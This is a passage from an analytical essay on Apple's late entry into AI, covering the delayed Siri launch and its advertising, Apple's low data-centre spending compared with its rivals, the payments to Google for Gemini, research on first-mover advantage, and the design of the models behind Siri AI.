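Apple's decision in March 2025 to delay the release fits Cook's rule well. Apple had strong commercial reasons to release something, since it had already run the advertisements and sold the phones, but it accepted public embarrassment and then lawsuits instead. If Rockwell is right that the first version worked, Apple gave up a usable product because it wanted a better one. Outsiders can't check his claim, though, and if the first version was too unreliable to release, Apple had no real choice and deserves less credit for the delay.

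The June 2024 announcement fits Cook's defence less well. Federighi said Apple showed the new Siri early because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of its thinking on AI. A company that doesn't mind arriving second doesn't need to provide that picture before it has a product. The early announcement is partly excusable, because Apple shows its new software every June to give developers a few months to adapt their apps, and Federighi says he and his colleagues were highly confident at the time. If so, they made an honest mistake about how long the work would take.

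The same excuse doesn't cover the advertising, because Apple aimed its television commercials at people choosing a phone, not at developers preparing their apps. Even if its managers still believed that the features would be ready by December, they were using a forecast to sell phones. Apple wanted the sales that come from having a product early, while its engineers still needed the time that Cook's rule allows. When Cook's interview appeared in October 2024, saying that Apple waits until a product is right, the company was advertising unfinished features.

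Cook's defenders could argue that his rule covers only when to release products, not how to market them, and on that narrow reading it holds. But a late entrant asks customers to pass over what others already sell and wait for something better, and they will do that only if they believe what the company says about the coming product.

Apple appears to have accepted the criticism. Federighi told Ulanoff in June 2025 that Apple would not name a date for the new Siri until the software was good enough to hand to testers. Apple did name a year, 2026, but didn't show Siri AI until June of that year. Developers were trying it by July, and the public had it 14 weeks after the announcement.

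## The case that holding back on AI spending was prudent

Cook used his four-word slogan to defend Apple's timing on grounds of quality, but Apple can also defend it on grounds of cost. While its rivals spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, Apple spent little and paid Google for the use of Gemini. This looks wise if foundation models become a commodity, as Axios suggested they might, because competition would keep the price of renting one low.

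### Why renting a model could be cheaper

A developer has to pay to train a model before anyone can use it, and that spending can't be undone. Answering requests costs extra, but only as the requests come in.

Suppose two developers have each spent $5 billion on models of equal quality, and a typical request costs either of them one cent to answer. A phone maker asks both for a price. The first wants to charge three cents to earn back its training costs. The second can offer two cents and still earn a cent per request, which is better than losing the customer, since its $5 billion is already spent. After enough rounds of bidding, the price falls close to one cent. The phone maker gets a good model while paying almost nothing towards its training, and the developers' investors bear the loss.

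For this to happen, a buyer needs several willing suppliers whose models are similar enough that users wouldn't notice a switch. Apple had a choice of supplier, since it discussed using technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before settling on Google. It's less clear that the models are similar enough. On a single question, a user will hardly notice whether a model is right 99% of the time or 97%. But if an agent's task takes 20 such steps, the better model would finish without a mistake about 82% of the time and the other only about 54%, again assuming that errors are independent. If Siri becomes an agent, the best supplier may still be able to charge Apple a premium.

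Apple also needs other companies to keep developing models. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of answering requests, developers would have no money left to train the next model. Some would give up, and the survivors could then raise their prices. This is less of a risk with Google than with most developers, because Google uses Gemini in its own products and would presumably keep training it without Apple's money.

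Cheap models would not make computing cheap, because every request still takes chips, electricity and space in a data centre. If models become interchangeable while data centres stay scarce, the owners of the data centres can charge more, and Apple will pay more to rent capacity from them.

### What Apple and its rivals spent

Apple's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, fell from $12.7 billion the previous year to $9 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 26 September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). The $9 billion figure matches the cash flows in Evans (2026), *Apple Q4 financials*, which show that Apple's operations brought in $145.1 billion and that $136.1 billion remained after capital expenditure. Apple's revenue for the year was $478.83 billion, according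 to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026).

The table compares this with the latest full fiscal year of four rivals. Microsoft's figures come from its *Form 8-K* (2026), Amazon's from its annual results, and Meta's from its annual results (2026). Alphabet's come from *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), an outside summary of its results.

| Company | Fiscal year ended | Capital expenditure | Revenue | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue |
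|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | September 2026 | $9.0 billion | $478.8 billion | 1.9% |
| Amazon | December 2025 | $131.8 billion | $716.9 billion | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | December 2025 | $91.4 billion | $403 billion | 22.7% |
| Microsoft | June 2026 | $115.9 billion | $331.8 billion | 34.9% |
| Meta | December 2025 | $72.2 billion | $201.0 billion | 35.9% |

The companies count spending differently. Meta includes the repayments on some long leases, which work much like buying on credit, and Amazon's total covers warehouses as well as data centres. But such differences can't explain a gap of nearly ten to one between Apple and Amazon, the most sparing of the four rivals. The gap has probably grown since, because the financial years of three rivals ended in December 2025. For 2026, Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and in its first-quarter results Meta (2026) forecast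 $125 billion to $145 billion.

Apple could have afforded to spend much more. At Amazon's ratio its bill would have been about $88 billion, and in the same year it spent $86.4 billion buying back its own shares, according to Evans. In a buyback a company purchases its shares and retires them, so each remaining share carries a slightly larger claim on the profits. At December's market value, $86.4 billion would buy only about 1.7% of Apple.

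Critics can fairly ask whether Apple's shareholders would have been better off with an $88 billion stake in data centres. The usual answer is that a buyback lets shareholders choose, since anyone who wants to own data centres can sell Apple shares and buy Microsoft's. That's a reasonable answer if the data centres would have been just another investment, but not if Apple needed them to make its own products good.

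### What capital expenditure leaves out

Apple's restraint did not extend to research. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026) compares that total with $34.55 billion a year earlier. The increase of more than $11.2 billion was larger than Apple's entire capital expenditure. Apple also spent more on research than Microsoft, which spent $35.6 billion.

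Nobody outside Apple can tell how much of this went on AI, because the figure covers all its hardware, software and services, and Apple also released a folding iPhone and a touch-screen MacBook Pro in autumn 2026. However, MacDailyNews reports that Apple's executives described their AI spending as an addition to what they had already planned for other products. Cook seems to have kept his July 2025 promise to increase AI investment significantly, though hardly any of the increase can have gone into buildings and machines that Apple owns, since its capital expenditure fell by more than a quarter.

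Apple also rents computing capacity. When a demanding Siri request runs in one of Google's data centres, Google bears the capital expenditure and Apple pays a running cost. In its November results announcement, Apple (2026) says it relies on other companies for compute and storage, among other things. Apple expects its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of its products and services, to fall to between 45% and 46% in the last quarter of 2026. Evans attributes the fall to more expensive memory chips and the cost of introducing Siri AI.

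Adding research to capital expenditure therefore gives a fairer comparison, although it still leaves out most of the rent. On that measure Apple spent 11.4% of its revenue and Microsoft 45.7%. Apple still looks frugal, but Microsoft's figure is now four times Apple's rather than about eighteen times. It is more accurate to credit Apple with holding back on data centres than with holding back on AI.

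### What the payment to Google amounts to

Bloomberg reported in 2025, before Apple and Google reached their agreement, that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. Apple's results announcement gives no figure for these payments.

Apple has about 2.5 billion active devices, so the reported payment comes to about 40 cents per device per year. The payment is about 0.76% of Apple's fiscal 2026 profit, which Xinhua reported as $132.18 billion.

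Both numbers in the division are uncertain. If only 500 million of the devices can run Siri AI, the cost is $2 for each of those. The $1 billion may now be too low, because the report came out before Apple decided to run its most demanding requests in Google's data centres.

But even a far larger payment would be cheap for a company of Apple's size. At $5 billion a year it would take 3.8% of the profit, and at $10 billion it would take 7.6%. The larger sum is still about a seventh of what Meta spent on capital assets in 2025. Only part of Alphabet's $91.4 billion went towards Gemini, though, since the same machines serve its search engine, YouTube and its cloud customers. Building one good model for Siri would have cost Apple much less than $91.4 billion.

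Renting was an easy decision on price alone. The more serious worry is that Apple may not be able to depend on a supplier that also competes with it.

### What Apple will not own

The opposing view is that Apple's rivals are buying something that lasts. When a lease ends, the tenant keeps nothing, while the owner still has the building, the power supply and the engineers who know how to run them. A company that trains its own models can also choose which abilities to work on next, without waiting for a supplier to develop them.

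Apple's rivals can point to results from their spending. Microsoft's property and equipment grew from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026. Revenue from Azure, its cloud service, passed $100 billion for the first time, and customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future business, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew by 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest growth in 18 quarters. Amazon's AI and chip businesses were each bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $25 billion.

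Those are good reasons for Microsoft and Amazon to build data centres, but weaker ones for Apple, which has no large cloud business to rent out spare capacity. If Apple built them for Siri and demand fell short, much of the equipment would stand idle. Meta is a closer comparison because it earns its money mainly from advertising. It still builds on this scale, evidently because it thinks its own products need the capacity.

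Most of Alphabet's investment has gone on equipment that it will have to replace early in the next decade. Anat Ashkenazi, the company's finance chief, said that about 60% had been spent on servers and 40% on "long duration assets", meaning data centres and networking equipment, according to *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings*. Technology companies typically write off servers over five or six years. Missing this generation of servers will therefore not leave Apple permanently behind, because it could buy the next one if it can get the sites and the electricity.

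Accounting rules also make heavy spending look cheaper at first, because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. Apple and Microsoft made almost the same profit in their latest fiscal years, $132.2 billion and $133.7 billion. But after capital expenditure, Apple had $136.1 billion of the year's cash left and Microsoft had about $67 billion. Microsoft deducted $38.5 billion from its profits for depreciation and similar costs, a third of what it spent on new property and equipment that year. Most of the remaining spending will reduce its profits in later years, even if customers no longer want the capacity.

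Amazon has less cash to spare. Its reported free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Over the twelve months to June 2026 it was minus $7.6 billion, which Amazon attributes mainly to its investments in AI. The Apple analyst Neil Cybart, whom Evans quotes, calculated that Apple's free cash flow was larger than that of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined. That doesn't settle whether holding back was prudent, because any company in the middle of a large building programme will be short of spare cash, even if what it builds later proves very profitable.

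Apple's decision not to build data centres on its rivals' scale looks sound because it had less use for them. The case for doing without a leading model of its own is weaker, and Apple may never have chosen to. It turned to Google only after missing its deadline for the new Siri. If its own models had been good enough, Apple would have needed many more servers to run them. Some of the saving therefore came from failing to build those models, and Cook deserves less credit for foresight than the cash flow suggests.

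### How rivals' spending raises Apple's costs

Apple stayed out of the data-centre building boom but still faces higher memory costs because of it. Phones and AI servers both need memory chips, and supply is limited, so technology companies' orders for their data centres raised prices for every other buyer. John Ternus called the increases "unprecedented", and Apple expects memory prices to keep rising into 2027, according to reports collected in *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Tsai also quotes Jason Snell of Six Colors, who said Apple has raised its prices "across the board" and is accepting lower margins.

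Apple's gross margin was 50.1% in the June quarter and 47.9% in the September quarter. Tariff refunds added about two percentage points in June and one in September. Without them, the margin fell from about 48% to about 47%, which Evans attributes to memory costs. A fall of one percentage point on the September quarter's sales is worth more than $1.1 billion, so rising memory prices may have cost Apple more in three months than Gemini reportedly costs it in a year.

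Apple's preference for running AI on the phone makes the problem worse. A model has to share the phone's memory with the owner's other apps, so a more capable model generally needs more memory in each of the many millions of phones Apple sells. Apple saves on servers but has to buy more of a component whose price its rivals are driving up.

This doesn't mean Apple should have built data centres, which would also have needed scarce memory. But Microsoft and Amazon can offset the higher costs with the money they earn from cloud customers in the boom, while Apple mostly just pays more.

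### How investors judged Apple in 2026

For the first seven months of 2026, Apple's restraint was popular with investors, many of whom doubted that spending on data centres would pay off. When Alphabet announced its capital expenditure plans for the year, its shares fell 7% within minutes. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s earnings report puts its AI safety premium to the test* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg article by Ryan Vlastelica, describes how investors moved money into Apple as a refuge. By 30 July, Apple's shares had risen 24% since the start of the year and 17% since the start of July, and its market value had repeatedly exceeded $5 trillion.

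That evening Apple (2026) reported revenue of $109.4 billion, a record for a June quarter and 16% more than a year earlier. The next morning the shares opened roughly 10% lower. Mendes (2026), in *Apple stock opens down roughly 10% following mixed Q3 2026 results*, called it Apple's biggest opening drop since August 2024 and linked it to the results and the outlook for the September quarter.

Apple's approach to AI had not changed overnight, so it can hardly explain such a sudden fall. The results were also less impressive than the record suggests. Earnings were $2.02 a share, against forecasts of about $1.89, but 11 cents came from tariff refunds. Without them, Apple would have earned $1.91, roughly what analysts had expected. Apple also warned that month that memory prices would put pressure on its business. The shares had risen 17% in a few weeks, so investors had presumably been hoping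 for better.

Investors took a more favourable view of AI spending in August. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s AI stance turns into stock market baggage as investor sentiment shifts* (2026) summarises a second article by Vlastelica, from 18 August. Strong results from Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had eased fears that they were overspending, and investors moved back into companies that stood to gain directly from AI. For several weeks Apple was among the worst performers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

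Apple's shares were only about 10% below their 28 July peak, roughly the same as the drop at the opening on 31 July. The new enthusiasm for AI seems to have lowered the price little further, but Apple missed the rise in other technology shares.

The way Apple's shares moved relative to the rest of the market is better evidence that attitudes to AI affected them. In July Apple rose while shares in chip makers fell sharply, and in August the reverse happened. The correlation between Apple and an index of chip companies had turned negative, meaning they often moved in opposite directions. Investors were apparently using Apple to bet against AI spending. They changed their minds within a few weeks although Apple's strategy had not changed, so their opinion in either month is weak evidence about whether that strategy was wise.

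The latest results, on 2 November, help separate the causes. Revenue was $114.5 billion, a record for a September quarter and above analysts' forecasts, but the shares fell by as much as 4% in after-hours trading before recovering to a loss of 2.2%, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Apple outpaces sales expectations*. Technology shares in general had been falling for several days because investors were again worried about the cost of AI. If attitudes to AI had been decisive, that worry should have helped Apple.

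The timing suggests that Apple's forecasts caused its shares to fall. Michael Parekh, a newsletter writer, notes that the shares barely moved when Apple published the results. They fell after managers told analysts on the call to expect slower growth in services and lower margins over the holidays. Sales in China had also been more than $1 billion below estimates. MacDailyNews' *Despite posting record earnings, Apple stock swoons* (2026) likewise attributes the fall to memory costs and the outlook for services.

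Apple's shares have since recovered. On 4 December MacDailyNews put the company's market value at about $5.04 trillion, close to its level in late July, before the gloom in August.

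## Whether Apple's past late entries support the argument

Cook defended Apple's late arrival to AI by listing other markets it had entered late, which MacRumors took to suggest that the company would play a major role in AI too. Apple did enter the markets for PCs, MP3 players, smartphones and tablets late, but with mixed results. Cook also left out several late entries that went badly.

### The four products Cook named

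The Mac is the weakest precedent because one of the personal computers that came before it was Apple's own. Hobbyists could buy the MITS Altair in 1975, and Apple had sold the Apple II since 1977. The Mac, released in January 1984 for $2,495, had a mouse, windows and icons. Xerox had offered these three years earlier on an office machine that cost more than $16,000.

But IBM had entered the market in 1981 with a PC that was not considered technically advanced, as Teece notes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper. By the end of 1984 IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of them. IBM and the makers of compatible machines took most of the market, and by 1997 Apple was close to bankruptcy and had only a few per cent of world PC sales. The Mac later recovered, but for its first two decades it lost to more widely available PCs despite being a better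 product.

The iPod fits Cook's argument much better. Portable MP3 players had been on sale since 1998, but the small ones held about an hour of music, and the ones with hard disks were bulky and slow to fill. In October 2001 Apple introduced a $399 player that fitted in a pocket, held about 1,000 songs and copied a CD in seconds. Apple still took until mid-2003 to sell its first million. Sales rose sharply after it made the iPod work with Windows and opened an online music store, and they peaked at almost 55 million in fiscal 2008. At its height the iPod had more than 70% of the American market.

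IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994, and by 2007 Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm had established smartphone businesses. Apple's iPhone, released that June, had a large screen that responded to several fingers at once and a browser that showed ordinary web pages. Apple sold a million in 74 days, 11.6 million in fiscal 2008 and 231 million in fiscal 2015. The iPhone has never accounted for most smartphones sold, and phones running Google's Android outsell it several times over, but it has earned most of the industry's profits.

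The first iPhone was also unfinished. It couldn't copy and paste text, used a slow mobile network and had no app store until July 2008. Apple made many of its revisions after people had bought the phone, which fits poorly with Cook's idea that Apple revises a product before releasing it.

Microsoft and its partners had been selling tablet computers since 2002. These ran ordinary Windows, usually needed a stylus and mostly cost more than a laptop. Apple released the iPad in April 2010, starting at $499. It used the iPhone's touch software and ran for about ten hours on a charge. Apple sold nearly 15 million in the first nine months and 71 million in fiscal 2013.

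In three of the four markets, Apple arrived late and did extremely well. The earlier products in those three markets were awkward to use, and most people did not own one. ChatGPT, by contrast, was easy to use from the start, and hundreds of millions of people were using it before Apple released Siri AI.

Cook's claim that Apple invented the "modern" versions of these products is fair for the iPhone, but it undermines the comparison with AI. If Apple designed the phone that everybody else copied, it was late to smartphones but first with the kind that people wanted. In generative AI, OpenAI released the product that others copied. Apple is therefore more like the phone makers that responded to the iPhone than like the Apple of 2007. A company in that position can still succeed, since Samsung was one of those phone makers and outsold Apple for about a decade.

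### The late entries he left out

Apple Maps is probably the best comparison for Siri AI, because both are services that Apple delivered through software updates to compete with established rivals. Google launched its maps in 2005, and the iPhone used them from the beginning. In September 2012 Apple replaced them with its own, which misplaced towns and landmarks and showed some bridges collapsing into rivers. Cook apologised within days and suggested that customers try competitors' maps while Apple improved its own. In 2018 Apple announced that it was rebuilding the map with data it had collected itself.

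Yet Apple Maps was not a commercial failure. By 2015 Apple was saying that people on its phones and tablets used it about three times as often as the next most popular map service. Apple kept many users, even though its product was neither first nor best, because Maps was already on the device and other apps opened it by default.

The HomePod, a speaker with Siri built in, did not have that advantage. Amazon had started selling the Echo in 2014 and Google its Home speaker in 2016. Apple missed its planned December 2017 release and launched the HomePod in February 2018 for $349, several times the price of the cheaper Echo models. Reviewers praised the sound, but many thought Siri was less capable than rival assistants. Apple cut the price in 2019 and stopped making the original in 2021. It has since sold a cheaper mini version and a second full-size model, but has not come close to Amazon's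 position in the smart speaker market.

Apple entered the headset market even later. Oculus and HTC had been selling virtual-reality headsets to consumers since 2016, and Meta was selling its Quest 3 for $499 when Apple released the Vision Pro in February 2024. Apple's headset had a sharper display and let people control it with their eyes and fingers, so it was arguably the best. But estimates put its first-year sales at fewer than half a million. Cook acknowledged to Cohen that at $3,500 it was "not a mass-market product", as 9to5Mac reported, and said that none of Apple's earlier successes had happened overnight. That was true of the iPod, but Apple sold its first million iPads in 28 days.

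Siri is a different kind of counterexample, because Apple was early. It bought the start-up behind Siri in 2010 and put the assistant on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Google already offered some spoken commands on Android, but Apple was the first large company to market a phone around a conversational assistant. Google Now followed in 2012 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014, and by the time Apple released the HomePod, many reviewers preferred the newer assistants. Apple owned the phone, the operating system and the distribution throughout, but these advantages, which Cook expected to set Apple apart in AI, hadn't kept Siri ahead.

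A table in Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel's *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation* lists innovators who lost to later entrants. It includes Apple as a later entrant that won in personal computers and in graphical interfaces, which it took up after Xerox, and as an innovator that lost with the Newton, a handheld organiser that the Palm Pilot beat. Cook could cite the Newton as further proof that being first doesn't guarantee success, but the Newton's failure doesn't show that Apple does well when it enters a market late.

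### Why a list of successes misleads

Cook has shown that many of Apple's great successes were late entries. To judge its prospects in AI from that record, one also needs to know how often its late entries succeeded and whether its early ones did worse. Suppose a company enters ten markets late and succeeds in four. If its chief executive mentions only those four, staff hear of a perfect record, and they would hear the same speech if the company had entered forty markets and succeeded in only four.

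Adding Maps, the HomePod and the Vision Pro to Cook's four examples makes Apple's record look much more ordinary, but a critic who picks failures to answer a list of successes isn't sampling fairly either. Cook could also have named the Apple Watch of 2015 and the AirPods of 2016, both late and both very successful. It isn't clear how to count the Mac or Maps. There are so few cases, chosen by people who already know the results, that a success rate calculated from Apple's history would mean little.

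Research on market entry has had the same problem in reverse. Many early studies used databases of surviving businesses, which left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt and made being first look safer than it was.

### What happened to the pioneers

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) looked for the missing pioneers by examining about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They used articles and books written as close as possible to the time each market began. Managers' memories were unreliable, since 52% of the firms in one widely used business database called themselves pioneers.

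They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand name. They had full data for 36 categories, from dishwashers to video games. For comparison, they traced the "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when each category began to grow.

| Results in 36 categories (Golder and Tellis) | Pioneers | Early leaders |
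|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market when studied | 11% | 53% |

On average the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Apple's gap of nearly four years between ChatGPT and Siri AI isn't long by that standard. Pioneers of durable goods, the group that includes most electronics, failed in 12 of 18 cases. Leaving out the pioneers that failed raises the pioneers' average market share in the study from 10% to 19%, which suggests how much a list of survivors can mislead.

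Personal computers were one of the 36 categories. Golder and Tellis named MITS as the pioneer and IBM as the leader, and said that Apple's advertising built on a popular belief that Apple had been first. Apple evidently saw some value in being first when it could plausibly claim to have been.

The table is weaker evidence for late entry than it seems. Golder and Tellis chose the pioneers by when they entered and the early leaders by how well they did, so the early leaders would be expected to have a better record. The table also leaves out the many firms that entered late and never led a market, which is the outcome Apple would need to worry about. The study shows that pioneers often fail, but it doesn't give a late entrant's odds of success.

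Whether a company counts as late also depends on how broadly researchers define its market. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, when it could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis used broad categories because, if every improvement created a new market, every leader would be a pioneer and nobody could disprove the claim that being first is an advantage. The same dispute applies to the iPhone, which was a late smartphone but an early example of a phone operated entirely by touch.

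Other studies have found benefits from being first. Lieberman and Montgomery report that among American money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first entrant averaged 29.2% of the market, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. VanderWerf and Mahon found that 54 of 66 published tests supported an advantage for first movers. But according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, they also found that tests measuring market share were far more likely to produce that result. When they set aside market share and some other questionable methods, the advantage disappeared.

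Boulding and Christen, whose work both reviews cite, found that pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. If AI assistants followed that pattern, ChatGPT's head start would give it a profit advantage until the mid-2030s, but an average across many industries is weak evidence about one product.

Marvin Lieberman of UCLA, who has followed this research for four decades, now believes that first movers on balance do badly. He advises very large companies to be fast followers, entering soon after the pioneer has paid to create the market, and does not recommend being a late follower. Google, Microsoft and Meta were fast followers of ChatGPT, and Apple was a late one. Lieberman's view therefore supports Cook's claim that Apple didn't need to be first, but not Cook's indifference to how much later Apple entered.

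### When being first pays

Order of entry affects a company's success only through the advantages or disadvantages it creates. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) identifies three ways a pioneer can benefit. It can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents, take scarce resources such as the best sites or suppliers before anyone else, and win customers who would later find it expensive or troublesome to switch. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

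Late entrants can benefit from the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching the public what the product is for. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 1981 study in which imitators copied patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. Late entrants can also wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new technology may let them overtake a pioneer that has become too committed to the old one.

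Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, tried to predict whether pioneers or later entrants would win, based on how quickly the technology improves and how quickly the market grows. When both change slowly, the pioneer has time to reach most customers, and what it has learned stays useful. When both change fast, new customers with no attachment to the pioneer keep arriving, and a newcomer can start with better technology. Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013), in *Entry Timing Strategies*, cite later studies that agree, including one that found no measurable first-mover advantage in security software, a turbulent business.

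Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016) ran a more detailed test in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*. They followed 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, which included the change from second-generation to third-generation networks. The new technology cut the first operators' advantage in profitability from 4.44 percentage points to 1.58, while their advantage in market share fell only from 1.39 points to 1.27. These are single-year effects, but most of an operator's share carries over to the next year, so even small effects on share add up. Faster market growth also reduced the first operators' advantage in share, but not in profitability.

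The pioneers kept some of their lead, so UCLA Anderson Review overstates the result when it says these advantages disappeared. Mobile networks also differ from AI assistants because a new operator needs radio spectrum and masts and can't simply offer an app.

Gomez and colleagues argue that whenever Apple missed a technological shift, it waited to enter or re-enter the market until it could use the next one. The iPod and iPhone fit this account well, since Apple built the iPod around a new, very small hard disk and the iPhone around a new kind of touchscreen. In AI assistants, however, Apple was the established company with an older product, Siri. OpenAI used a new technology, the large language model, to overtake it, roughly as Apple had overtaken BlackBerry with the iPhone.

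Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, found that pioneers do better where buyers want variety and worse where they mainly want quality. Pioneers also had lower market shares and higher failure rates where later technology was much better than early technology. The finding about quality favours Cook's rule, because most people want roughly the same thing from an assistant, which is correct answers. Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage* gives the example of Zantac, a later ulcer drug that had fewer side effects than the pioneer and became the world's best-selling prescription medicine within a few years.

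Teece asks the slightly different question of who profits from an invention once others can copy it. He answers that it is often the firm that owns the complementary assets, the other things an invention needs to reach buyers, such as factories, sales channels, repair services or compatible software. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, a great advance in medical imaging, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Patents or secrecy can protect an inventor for a while, but Teece thinks strong protection is the exception.

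He adds that complementary assets matter less while firms are still competing over a product's basic design. At that stage, a company needs to stay close to its customers so that it can change course. Once one design has won, firms compete on price and scale, and factories and distribution become decisive. On this view, owning the iPhone becomes more valuable as AI assistants settle into a standard form.

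### How AI assistants compare

Switching costs are still low for chatbots, which favours a late entrant. Someone can keep two on the same phone, ask both the same question and drop the one that answers worse. But leaving gets harder as an assistant builds up a record of its user's preferences, past projects and connected accounts, so each year of delay leaves Apple with more people to win back. Switching costs also help Apple, because replacing an iPhone is far more trouble than deleting an app.

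Network effects, which often protect an early leader, are also fairly weak for chatbots. Unlike a messaging service, a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends all use a different one. Many people are still choosing their first assistant, so Apple doesn't have to win every user from a rival.

Apple's rivals had a long head start in learning from public use, which counts against Apple. *Disruptive Timing*, a mathematical model of when firms should enter a market, assumes that a newcomer starts to gain its own experience only when it enters with its technology. It also assumes that an established firm gives up what it has learned about its old technology when it switches to the new one. Apple had both disadvantages, since it started late with language models and much of what it knew about Siri's command system was of little use for the replacement.

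The effect of rapid model improvement on a late entrant is harder to judge. By Suarez and Lanzolla's reasoning it should help, because the model behind Siri AI is far better than anything available in 2022. But that reasoning works best when the pioneer is stuck with old technology. A company that made steam cars couldn't easily switch its factory to petrol engines, while OpenAI and Google replace their own models several times a year, so they have current models too. Lieberman and Montgomery describe something similar at Samsung, which led in successive generations of memory chips by reinvesting the high early profits from each.

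Fast improvement is also awkward for a company that wants to wait until its product is the best. An MP3 player that was the best at launch might stay the best for a year or more, but an assistant can be overtaken within weeks, and Apple makes most of its large software changes once a year. More frequent updates would help, but would also mean releasing Siri AI in a less finished state than Cook's rule suggests.

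Apple's limited spending on data centres also weakens the comparison with successful latecomers. Golder and Tellis thought the early leaders won because they saw an opportunity and committed large resources to it. Lieberman and Montgomery summarise a study of 4,480 firms in China, which found that followers earned higher profits if they committed more resources, though they didn't gain market share. Apple's record with the iPod and iPhone doesn't show whether a latecomer can win while renting the most expensive part of the product.

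Apple is strongest in its **control of distribution**, and Teece's theory explains why. Several companies can now make a capable model, so the technology is not well protected, but hardly any apart from Apple and Google (through Android) have a billion or more devices on which to install an assistant. Apple lacked this advantage with the HomePod and the Vision Pro because it had to persuade people to buy another device.

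Siri and Maps suggest that distribution can give Apple time to improve a product but can't make the product good. Siri was on every iPhone, yet people who wanted a better assistant eventually found one elsewhere. Being the default kept enough people using Maps for Apple to spend years repairing it. If Siri AI follows Maps, Apple may well get away with having been late. But that would be because of its existing hold on iPhone owners, and Cook's rule requires Apple to have the better assistant.

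## How good the new Siri is

Apple Maps kept its users while Apple fixed it, but Cook had promised that Apple's AI would be the best. Most people outside Apple couldn't judge that promise until the company released Siri AI to the public in September 2026.

"Best" can mean at least five things here. An assistant may answer questions about the world most accurately, act most reliably inside apps, make the best use of its owner's personal context, protect privacy best, or work for the most people, on the devices they own and in the languages they speak. An assistant can do very well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a chatbot that solves hard mathematics can't find a hotel booking in mail it has no access to.

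### The models behind Siri AI

Siri AI runs on the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Apple's technical account describes five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". A model's parameters are the numbers that engineers adjust when they train it.

| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General language tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
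| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | Expressive voices and dictation, among other things, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Everyday requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On Apple's chips in Private Cloud Compute | Creating and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, as part of Private Cloud Compute | Complex reasoning and the use of tools by agents |

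AFM 3 Core Advanced has the most unusual design, because Apple keeps the model in flash storage, alongside the owner's photos and apps. A language model normally has to fit entirely into a device's working memory, and this one's 20 billion parameters would fill most of a phone's. At half a byte each, for instance, they would need 10 gigabytes. When a request comes in, a small part of the model processes it and selects the groups of parameters, called experts, that suit the task. The device copies those into working memory and combines them with a shared core. Only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time, which would need 0.5 to 2 gigabytes at the same half a byte each.

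Other models with experts usually select them again for every word or part of a word. Flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects its experts once per request and occasionally updates the selection while generating the answer.

Apple's managers have been keen to limit the credit Google gets. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Craig Federighi told journalists in June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple had used proprietary data to train the four models that run on its own chips, and had "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

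MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) takes this to mean distillation, in which engineers collect a strong model's answers to many prompts and train another model to respond similarly. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without containing any of its parameters. Federighi's "none" can therefore be literally true even if Apple's models would have been much worse without Gemini.

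Google's contribution to AFM 3 Cloud Pro is less clear. Stuff's *I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* describes the model that handles complex reasoning as a custom Gemini model. Apple lists it as one of its own models and says that all five had a common foundation before they were specialised. Apple is better placed to know, but it also has more reason to play down Google's contribution.

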